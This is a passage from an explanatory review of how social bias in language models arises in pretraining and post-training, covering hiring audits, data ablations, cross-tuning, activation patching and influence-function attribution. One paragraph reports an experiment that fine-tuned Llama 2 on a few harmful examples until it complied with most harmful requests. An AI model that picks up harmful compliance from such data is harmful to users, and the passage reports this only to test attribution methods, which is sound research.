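A second hiring study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), compared ten pairs of base and post-trained models across 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés that stated the applicants' gender, race and disability status. The table gives each group's effect on the log odds of selection, and the last column divides that effect by the effect of one year of education.

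| Group | Before → after | Growth | Equivalent in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 → +0.126 | 5.0 times | +1.2 → +1.3 |
| Black | +0.019 → +0.096 | 5.1 times | +0.9 → +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 → −0.087 | 2.5 times | −1.6 → −0.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the advantages of female and Black applicants and worsened the penalty for disabled applicants. All three effects did grow in absolute terms, but the weight on every qualification also grew, by 3.4 to 4.5 times. The gender and race effects grew somewhat more than that, while the disability penalty grew less, so disability came to matter less relative to qualifications. The "before" figures in the last column are imprecise because the base models' choices were so erratic that the regression explained almost none of their variation.

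The increases for women and Black applicants were much more consistent than in Bone and colleagues' audit. Stating a group outright may produce a stronger response than signaling it with a name, as it did in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage audit.

Wang and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the safety-related part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 34 percent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 percent less common than for race. This could explain why disabled applicants gained no advantage, but the evidence is a correlation across only three groups, and they did not retrain the model on more balanced data.

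*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction-tuned models showed stronger versions of three human reasoning errors, including a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Instruction tuning seemed to be responsible, but when Itzhak and colleagues later swapped instruction data between base models, they traced such biases mainly to pretraining. Evidence on social stereotypes also suggests that bias comes mainly from pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that overall bias stayed fairly stable after pretraining when the researchers compared sentence probabilities instead of requiring answers.

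### Experiments that could separate the two

The most direct experiment would train the base model on the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses this approach, called train-before-test, as a way to keep models from scoring higher just because they have seen more of a task. For hiring, researchers could briefly fine-tune both the base and post-trained models to choose between applicants whose profiles list qualifications but no names, dates or other signs of age. They would then repeat the audit with graduation years restored.

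Olmo's original age gap was 5.1 points in the base model and 9.3 in the finished one. Suppose both versions use skills equally well after practice. If the base model's gap has risen to about 9 points, it already had the stronger preference but had done the task too poorly to show it. If the gap is still about 5 points, post-training strengthened the preference. A gap in between would mean that each explanation accounts for part of the difference.

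The practice examples could introduce their own bias, for instance by rewarding familiarity with new software. Researchers would need several practice sets and random seeds, and a control that gives the same practice to a model with no age gap. Showing the base model a few worked examples in the prompt would take less compute, but may not be enough. Yahia and colleagues gave early checkpoints five examples, and many still failed to produce valid answers.

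Another test looks inside both versions. Yahia and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one stereotyped word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" after a mention of Italy. They first measured how strongly a model preferred the stereotyped sentence, then disrupted its reading of the group's name with random noise. Finally they restored the activations at one point in the network and calculated how much of the preference returned:

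recovery = (restored − disrupted) / (original − disrupted)

If the preference starts at 0.30, falls to 0.10 after disruption and rises to 0.26 after restoration, the restoration has recovered 0.16 of the 0.20 lost, or 80 percent. In three families of small models, activations copied from the base model restored the post-trained model's preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activations did. This suggests that post-training kept the base model's internal representation of the stereotype.

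Researchers could copy the activations for a graduation year in the same way. If this worked, it would show that the base model represents age in a form the finished model can use, but not that the base model already preferred younger applicants. Post-training could have added that preference using the existing representation of age.

Comparing two kinds of post-training would address that possibility. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) made this comparison for a model's preference for harmless options. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference stayed flat through SFT and rose sharply during preference optimisation. Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same sequence of stages without developing the preference. The first model's preference data ranked chat responses, while the second's ranked the quality of reasoning, so the content of the data is a better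 explanation than preference optimisation in general. Similarly, if an age gap appeared after training on one set of instruction data but not after training on another that taught the task equally well, better task performance alone could not explain the gap.

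## Retraining models with different data

Researchers can find out what post-training adds by changing its data and repeating an audit. To test the pretraining text the same way, they have to edit it and retrain the model with several random seeds. This is the strongest test available because, when only the text changes, no other factor can explain a change in the output.

Few groups can afford even one full run of a large model, so most experiments use a cheaper substitute.

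| Substitute | What researchers change | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Train small models from scratch | The whole corpus | Whether larger models respond the same way |
| Restart from a late checkpoint | The last part of the pretraining text | The effect of the earlier text |
| Continue pretraining on new text | What the model reads after its original corpus | How much the original corpus limits the change |
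| Swap instruction data between base models | The post-training data | Which feature of pretraining matters |

*Dolma* (2024) describes how the developers of the Dolma corpus tested each important decision about its data. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on the altered data, stopped after 150 billion tokens, and compared it with a model trained on a baseline. Researchers call this a data ablation. *DataDecide* (2025) provides a much larger set of such models, trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with at most 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The amount of computing grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the largest of these runs takes well under a thousandth of the computing used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

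An ablation needs a comparison model. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model only on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They then searched its activations for features that responded to themes such as marriage and class, and found that the most stable ones concerned gender and kinship. They knew exactly what the training data contained, but without a second model trained on other books, they could not tell which features came from these novels and which would come from almost any English prose.

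### Editing part of the text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pythia*. Pythia is a family of open models all trained on the same text in the same order. They went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens, or 7 percent, before the end of training, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and trained to the end again. They did this for four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for one of them they also edited the last 21 percent of the training text.

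The edit reduced stereotyping in every model on WinoBias, a test of whether a model prefers the stereotypical pronoun for a person in a given job. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Gender bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a counterpart, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same claim about young people. The models still predicted text in general almost as well as before.

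Because the order of the text stayed the same, this is good evidence that the pronouns caused the change. It is less clear what the models learned from them. The edit made nearly all the pronouns feminine instead of balancing them, so the models may just have learned to expect "she" everywhere. If half the jobs in a test are stereotypically female, a model that always prefers "she" scores 50 percent and looks unbiased. A uniform shift like this would not normally push the score below 50, though, so the largest model probably also learned something about particular jobs.

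In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced how a change in training text affected a model's decisions. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They then scored each model's responses to 62 political statements on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and a similar economic scale. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

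The researchers next fine-tuned four of the partisan RoBERTa models on the same examples of hate speech and misinformation. The models' overall scores for detecting hate speech were nearly the same, but their scores for particular targets differed. The model trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 on hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, compared with 88.4 for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The right-leaning Reddit model scored slightly higher on hate speech against white people, 86.9 to 86.2. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting attacks on dominant groups, but that did not hold for attacks on men, where the right-leaning Reddit model had the lowest score of the four. The experiment shows that different pretraining text can change decisions even when the fine-tuning data are the same, but not which feature of the text was responsible,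 since left-leaning and right-leaning writers also differ in topics and style.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) addressed that problem by adding a control to each edit. BabyLMs are small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard. A training run took about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with more than 500 for BERT, so the researchers could train from scratch many times.

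In one experiment, researchers balanced the corpus by adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. This made the corpus 59 percent larger. Because repetition alone might change a model, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Its bias fell only slightly, while the model trained on the balanced corpus showed a clear reduction, and the result held across four random seeds. Balancing gender therefore reduced bias beyond any effect of repeating sentences.

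Trhlik and colleagues tested toxic language in a similar way. About 3.4 percent of the sentences were toxic or hateful, and removing them reduced bias considerably more than removing the same number of harmless ones. But when another language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its own biases. Another possible reason is that the rewriting was meant to preserve each sentence's meaning, so a sentence calling a group lazy might still have linked the group with laziness in milder words. If so, the bias comes from what the sentences claim about groups rather than from their rudeness.

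These small models are reasonable stand-ins for BERT. When the researchers applied the same bias-reduction methods to both, the changes in bias and performance were closely correlated (0.98). That correlation is probably too high, because it is calculated using the weighting of bias and performance that maximizes it, and the researchers compared only a few methods. BabyLMs are also too limited for realistic decision tasks, so the results concern preferences between sentences.

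### Swapping instruction data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky kept the pretraining text the same and changed the training that followed. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number sways an estimate. To test for this, they asked a model, in the role of a manager, what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The model answered once with a neutral question and once after a question about allocating more than 74 percent. If it answers 50 percent the first time and 70 percent the second, its bias score is (70 − 50) / 70 = 0.29. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model's answer moved in the opposite direction to people's.

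Itzhak and colleagues first measured how much bias scores vary by chance, by fine-tuning each model three times on the same data with different random seeds. Some biases varied a great deal. Three versions of OLMo-7B that differed only in seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, though all three scored 45 or 46 percent on a general-knowledge exam. Averaging over seeds made the results more reliable. The averages for OLMo correlated at 0.49 with the bias scores of the developers' own fine-tuned version, and the corresponding correlation for Google's T5-11B was 0.59.

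They then used a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on a dataset called Tulu-2, and T5's developers had used one called Flan. Itzhak and colleagues tuned both models on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination. These invented scores for one bias show what the design adds:

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
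| Model B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | |

If the developers had released only model A tuned on X and model B tuned on Y, nobody could tell whether the pretrained model or the dataset caused the 0.34 difference in their scores. With all four combinations, the pretrained model accounts for 0.37 − 0.08 = 0.29 of the difference and the dataset for 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. If scores typically vary by 0.1 between seeds, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 / √3 = 0.06, so the effect of the model is clear, but the effect of the dataset could be chance.

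Belief bias, one of the real biases, showed much the same pattern. It is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. It averaged −0.20 in OLMo trained on Tulu-2 and −0.23 in OLMo trained on Flan, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 in T5. Changing the instruction data made almost no difference, although the researchers had chosen this bias because the two original models differed on it.

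To compare all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between models. On average, two models with the same pretrained base were 11 percent closer than two with different bases, while two models with the same instruction data were only 4 percent closer than two with different data. The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. This check matters because Itzhak and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights in their own models to save computing.

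There is good evidence for their conclusion that pretraining matters more than instruction data. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a lot and much of the variation followed neither factor. The results are less informative about social bias because only one of the 32 tests concerned stereotyping, and its average score in all four combinations was too close to zero to count as a bias by the researchers' threshold.

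"Pretraining" here includes more than the training text. T5 has 11 billion parameters and OLMo 7 billion, they have different architectures, and T5 learned by filling gaps in sentences while OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these differences could help explain why models with the same base resemble each other. In Maslenkova and colleagues' opioid study, both the architecture and the corpus affected the direction of bias. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers need models that differ only in what they were trained on.

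### When a bias appears in pretraining

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from several sets of models that allow such comparisons. They mainly compared the probabilities that models assign to paired sentences in CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

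They defined bias acquisition as the part of pretraining in which this score rises most steeply. In OLMo 2 1B, that was the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82 percent of pretraining. BabyLMs also acquired most of their bias early. But OLMo 2 1B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so its first 7 percent contained about 270 billion, nearly three times as many as each *DataDecide* model was trained on in total.

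In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46 percent before training to 50 percent after 3,000 steps and 58 percent after 20,000. The untrained model scored only 21 percent on religion, although it had learned nothing about religion, so differences in the length and wording of the paired sentences can evidently affect the score. A score of 50 percent is therefore not a reliable sign of an unbiased model, and changes over training are easier to interpret.

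Bias rose together with general language ability, with a correlation of 0.90 between the CrowS-Pairs score and a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage. Yahia and colleagues propose that the model learns both from the same frequent word patterns. Any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate, however, so they also compared the stereotypes with the corpus. For a pair of sentences calling Italians lazy or diligent, they calculated

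ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

from words that appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text. A positive value means that the corpus favours the stereotype. They then tested whether the model's preference was stronger for pairs with a higher ΔPMI, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no such relationship at the start. It became consistently positive on both tests from step 2,000, and later training largely preserved it. Pythia 1B, trained on a different corpus, showed the same pattern.

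This fits the idea that models learn stereotypes from co-occurrence. It is also roughly what we would expect of any language model, since pretraining rewards assigning higher probabilities to words that often appear together. Nobody edited the word pairs to see whether the preferences would change, and the test does not involve decisions about people.

### Seeds and data recipes

Yahia and colleagues measured the effect of chance in pretraining by comparing the ten models with 410 million parameters from *PolyPythias* (2025), which extended Pythia to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. They measured the effect of the text by comparing the 25 *DataDecide* models with 1 billion parameters. The corpora of these models, or "recipes", mix and filter web text and other sources in different ways.

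| | Ten seeds, same text | 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, lowest to highest | 48.8% to 52.8% | 52.0% to 59.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs, standard deviation | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| StereoSet, lowest to highest | 56.6% to 59.5% | 59.4% to 63.7% |
| StereoSet, standard deviation | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

Changing the recipe produced only a little more variation than changing the seed. Differences within single categories were larger than the averages show. On stereotypes about physical appearance, the scores of the ten seeds ranged from 46 to 65 percent. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the whole range amounts to a difference of 14 pairs.

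Yahia and colleagues tested one model per recipe, so the differences between recipes are partly due to chance. If two models differ only in their seeds, the standard deviation of the gap between them is √2 times that of a single model, or about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. A gap of less than two standard deviations, or about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.4 on StereoSet, could therefore easily be due to chance. These limits are rough because the variation between seeds was measured on a smaller model.

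The mixtures of two corpora show why this matters. Dolma 1.7 combines several kinds of sources, while DCLM-Baseline consists of filtered web text.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mixture | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

Yahia and colleagues point out that the StereoSet scores do not steadily rise or fall as the mixture changes. The 75 percent mixture scored higher than either corpus alone, but it exceeded pure DCLM-Baseline by only 1.6 points, so the peak may be due to chance. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rose at every step. If the mixture had no effect, five scores would fall in that order only once in 120 times, so the corpus probably did matter there, even though no two neighbouring mixtures differ clearly.

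The effect of filtering depended on the corpus. Keeping only the 10 percent of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points with one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 with another. Removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7 brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The largest change came from the strictest educational filter, which kept 3 percent of DCLM-Baseline and lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2 to 52.0 percent. That drop is much larger than changing the random seed usually produces, but it is also the most extreme of many comparisons. The same filter lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points. Developers therefore cannot assume that a filter will reduce every bias or have the same effect on another corpus.

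### What activation patching locates

Yahia and colleagues also looked for where in the model a stereotype takes effect. They used activation patching (described earlier), disrupting a group's name with noise, restoring the original activation at one word and layer, and measuring how much of the preference returned.

In OLMo 2 1B before post-training, restoring the group's name at the first layer recovered 58 to 76 percent of what the noise had removed, depending on the type of bias. After post-training, it recovered 66 to 70 percent. When the researchers copied activations between the base and post-trained versions of three models, recovery from restoring the name at the first layer changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

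These percentages apply only to the part of the preference that the noise removed. For gender in OLMo 2, the preference was 0.241 on a logarithmic scale, and noise reduced it by 0.096, or 40 percent. The other 60 percent remained even though the noise disrupted the model's processing of the group's name. The noise may have left some information about the name intact, or the model may assign some stereotyped words a higher probability whichever group the sentence is about.

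In patching experiments, researchers change an activation and observe the result. This shows that the activation contributes to the preference, but not how training created it. Suppose one model learned a stereotype from news reports and another learned it from jokes on a forum. Both might store it at the same word and layer, and patching would then give the same result for both. To link the stereotype to particular text, researchers would have to change the training text.

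### Why the results of pretraining and post-training studies differ

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. But Bone and colleagues found that post-training widened the age gap in most of the model families they audited, and Gadhia and colleagues found that it more than doubled the odds of a female character in the stories they collected from Olmo 3. These findings can all be correct because the studies measured different things.

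A preference between two sentences shows which words a model expects. A hiring choice also depends on how much the model relies on that expectation when it has the applicant's qualifications. In the earlier simplified equation for an association's effect on a score, a × w × b, post-training could leave the association a unchanged and raise its weight w. With a = 10 and b = 0.2, raising w from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the effect on an applicant's score, from 0.2 to 0.6 points, without changing the result of the sentence test. Post-training could also teach a model to ignore a stereotype when comparing applicants without removing it from the model's expectations about text.

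Yahia and colleagues chose sentence tests for practical reasons. When they tried a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. Sentence tests can be used on every checkpoint, but they may miss changes that appear only when a model performs a task.

Even on sentence tests, the overall pattern was more stable than the individual results. Post-training strengthened preferences for stereotypes about professions by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and 10 percent in Qwen 2.5. In Llama 3.2, the estimated preference was 9 percent weaker after post-training, though that change could be due to chance.

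Cross-tuning can show whether two instruction datasets have different effects, but not how much bias they add in common. If both datasets in the invented example had raised every score by 0.2, the calculated dataset effect would still be 0.05 and the models would still group by their pretrained base. *Instructed to Bias* found that instruction tuning can strengthen cognitive biases, which is consistent with the differences between models coming mainly from pretraining.

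A bias learned early in training can still be changed later. In the Pythia experiment, editing only the last 7 percent of the training text changed the models' gender bias. That edit was extreme, since it affected masculine pronouns throughout billions of tokens. Ordinary post-training uses far less text, which seldom contradicts a stereotype so consistently. This may be why it usually leaves a model's preferences between sentences almost unchanged.

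### Biases that every corpus shares

Comparing corpora has the same weakness as comparing instruction datasets. Suppose a model's bias is

B = b₀ + c × f

where f is how strongly the corpus links a group with a trait, c is how much that link affects the model, and b₀ covers all other causes. The difference between models trained on two corpora is then c × (f₁ − f₂). If both corpora contain the link to the same degree, the difference is zero, however large c is.

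For example, suppose the link between older workers and decline has a strength of 0.50 in one corpus and 0.52 in another, and c is 12 percentage points. The link adds 6.0 points to the age gap in hiring in the first model and 6.2 in the second. This difference of about 0.2 points is far too small to distinguish from the effect of changing the random seed, so the researchers might conclude that the text hardly matters. If they instead edited the first corpus until the link fell to 0.10, the gap would shrink by 4.8 points.

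This concern is realistic because most open corpora start from Common Crawl. All 25 recipes gave StereoSet scores between 59 and 64 percent. Comparing the recipes can help explain the 4-point spread, but not why every model scored at least 59. The part of the score that all the models share could come from stereotypes common across the web, or from the way the test's sentences are written.

Only an edit that takes a corpus outside the usual range can separate these possibilities, as the gender-balanced BabyLM corpus did for gender. For age bias in hiring, researchers could swap the ages in sentences about work, make an equal number of irrelevant edits in a control corpus, and train models with several random seeds on each corpus. The models would need to be able to compare two applicants, which rules out those that take the least compute to train.

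## Tracing a biased output to particular documents

Before researchers can retrain a model on edited text, they have to decide what to edit. Training data attribution finds candidates by working backwards from the output. Suppose a model completes "Older workers are" with "slow". An attribution method scores each training document by estimating how much less probable "slow" would be if developers retrained the model without it.

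Measuring exactly how each document affected a biased output would take a separate training run for every document. Brunet and colleagues avoided this for word embeddings by using an influence function to estimate each document's effect, and many attribution methods for language models use the same idea.

### The influence function step by step

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from how a model is trained. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts a text z. For a language model, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all n documents as low as possible.

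To isolate one document z, add its loss a second time with an adjustable factor ε:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/n the document drops out. At the lowest point, the slope of this sum is zero for every weight. If ε changes slightly, the weights have to shift to bring the slopes back to zero. Per unit of ε, they shift by

−H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the document's gradient, a list of the slopes of its loss, one for each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes. Where the average loss curves steeply, a small shift in the weights is enough to balance the document's gradient.

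Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the output under study, called the query q, and setting ε to −1/n gives the effect of removing the document:

increase in the loss on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that the query would become less probable without the document, so the document supported it.

An invented model with a single weight shows the calculation. It can only complete "Older workers are" with "slow" or "quick", and the probability of "slow" is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Its training text has 100 documents, of which 60 end in "slow" and 40 in "quick", so training settles on a probability of 0.6. The query is "slow". Its slope is −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4, and so is the slope of each document that ends in "slow". The curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Removing one of those documents should therefore raise the loss on the query by

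(1/100) × (−0.4) × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = 0.0067

Retraining on the other 99 documents gives a probability of 59/99, or 0.596, and raises the loss by 0.0068. A document ending in "quick" has a slope of 0.6 and an influence of −0.0100, so removing it would make "slow" more probable.

### Approximations for large models

With one weight, the Hessian H is a single number. The smaller of the two model sizes that Sindlinger and colleagues used has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Researchers usually handle this by adding a constant to the curvature, which makes the calculation possible but makes the result differ more from the actual effect of removing a document.

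Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations that differ in how they treat the curvature. All three first compress the gradients and scale them to equal length, so that long or unusual texts do not dominate.

| Method | What replaces the exact curvature |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (GradSim) | Nothing. A document scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the query's |
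| TrackStar | A table of how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together, which reduces the weight of directions that many queries share |
| K-FAC | An estimate for each layer of the model, built from two smaller tables: one for the numbers entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output |

GradSim takes the least compute because it needs no extra pass over the training text to estimate curvature. In theory, K-FAC approximates the true curvature most closely.

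Plain text search is much simpler than any of these. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information from the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had not been trained on them.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the difference between finding similar text and finding influential text. They applied a new method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of C4. They used 5,415 facts as queries, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and checked whether the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact included one that stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability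 of the answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar, a gradient method, was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. The test for the second result measured the effect of training on a passage again at the end of training. This somewhat favours gradient methods, because they calculate roughly the direction in which a training step moves the weights. The effect may also differ from that of never having trained on the passage.

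Some influential passages were only indirectly connected to the fact. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from associations with the name. In audits that use applicants' names, the model may also rely on such associations, and a search for passages about an applicant's supposed failings would miss the text they came from. But a surprising result can also be an error in the tracing, since the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was an unrelated podcast announcement.

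### Testing the scores by removing the text

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify text known to matter. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If the first model got a test question right and the second got it wrong, they treated the removed sentences as the source of the right answer. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

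They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, each question was a pair of sentences, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. These are the results for the largest training set:

| Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full → filtered | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% → 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
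| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% → 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% → 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% → 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

The last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences that had the property. BM25 scored 100 percent on "himself" because a search for a word finds sentences that contain it. It roughly matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two properties.

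Facts were harder to trace. A model trained on Wikipedia learned 20.5 percent of 3,221 facts that had enough support in the text, and 17.3 percent after the researchers removed the supporting sentences. At most 26 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, compared with at most 35 percent for a model trained on another corpus. TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC did nearly as well.

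These shares are far above chance, since the researchers removed only about 1 percent of the Wikipedia sentences for all the facts together. Many of the other top sentences were also relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help the model connect "boy" with a masculine pronoun. In K-FAC's results for Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one part of the fact. About 22 percent were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling the gradients to equal length probably helped these fragments rank highly, because a single name makes up more of a very short text.

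Some of the apparent failures may come from the test. Removing the Wikipedia sentences turned 261 correct answers into wrong ones, but it also turned 158 wrong answers into correct ones. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw could help the model choose Prague as the Czech capital. The two models were also trained on their sentences in different orders, which can change answers by chance. Some of the 261 new errors may therefore have had little to do with the removed sentences, in which case no method could have traced them there. The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "which" questions missed 38 percent of the sentences it should have selected, and 38 percent of those it did select were wrong.

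The study therefore supports using influence scores to find candidate documents. But a high score does not show that a document contains the property being traced, even when that property is a grammar rule or fact chosen because it should depend on particular sentences. A stereotype is likely to be harder to trace.

### Disagreement between methods

Sindlinger and colleagues write that *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models, and that it observed that surface features of the text affected the scores more than meaning did.

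Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly performed poorly. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then tried to trace its harmful answers back to the 20. Three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first in 0.1 to 7.3 percent of cases. A method that compared the model's internal activations for two texts did so in 97.7 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in approximating the loss curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum. They also argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

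The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since the model complied with 90 percent of harmful test requests after training on the mixture and less than 1 percent after training on harmless examples alone. But Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of each example, and comparing activations may succeed because harmful requests resemble each other. The gradient methods may also have done badly for a fixable reason, because the formulas that Li and colleagues give do not scale gradients to equal length. In Chang and colleagues' C4 test, this step raised the share of facts with a supporting passage from 1.5 to 39.3 percent.

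*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. For random pairs of training documents, the researchers tested how often one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only when methods using embeddings were compared with methods using shared words.

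Two auditors could blame different documents for the same biased answer just because they used different methods. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models to check which rankings were right, but they noticed that BM25 often matched documents on repeated prompt templates, which is a reason to distrust it for instruction data.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *DATE-LM* that no attribution method was best at every task and that simpler techniques sometimes worked just as well. Attribution methods became much worse at finding unsafe training examples when the data also contained safe refusals of similar requests. They may have the same problem with stereotypes, because an article that rejects a stereotype can share most of its words with one that endorses it.

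*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a newer method that works backwards from the output to the training documents. It trains one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then compares how well the two copies predict each training document. This avoids calculating a separate gradient for every document, and the method's scores agreed strongly with the results of retraining from scratch.

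### Stereotypes spread over millions of documents

Even a perfect estimate of one document's effect may explain little of a stereotype, because many documents can cause it together while each has little influence. Suppose the invented corpus grows to 10 million documents, with 6 million ending in "slow" and 4 million in "quick". The model still gives "slow" a probability of 0.6, but removing one "slow" document now raises the loss by only about 0.00000007.

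Adding up the individual scores can underestimate the effect of removing many documents together. For 3 million of the "slow" documents, the scores add up to 0.20, but removing all 3 million would raise the loss by 0.34 and lower the probability from 60 to 43 percent. This happens because each score estimates the effect of removing one document while all the others stay in place. In a real model, the mismatch could be much greater. If two articles contain the same association and either one is enough for the model to learn it, removing one changes nothing and both get a score near zero.

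Random variation between training runs makes the small effect of a single ordinary web page impossible to check. Ten models that differed only in their random seeds had CrowS-Pairs scores spread over 4 points, far more than one such page is likely to change the score. Brunet and colleagues reversed an association by removing a small share of a corpus, but they studied word embeddings, and their tests depended heavily on a few rare words.

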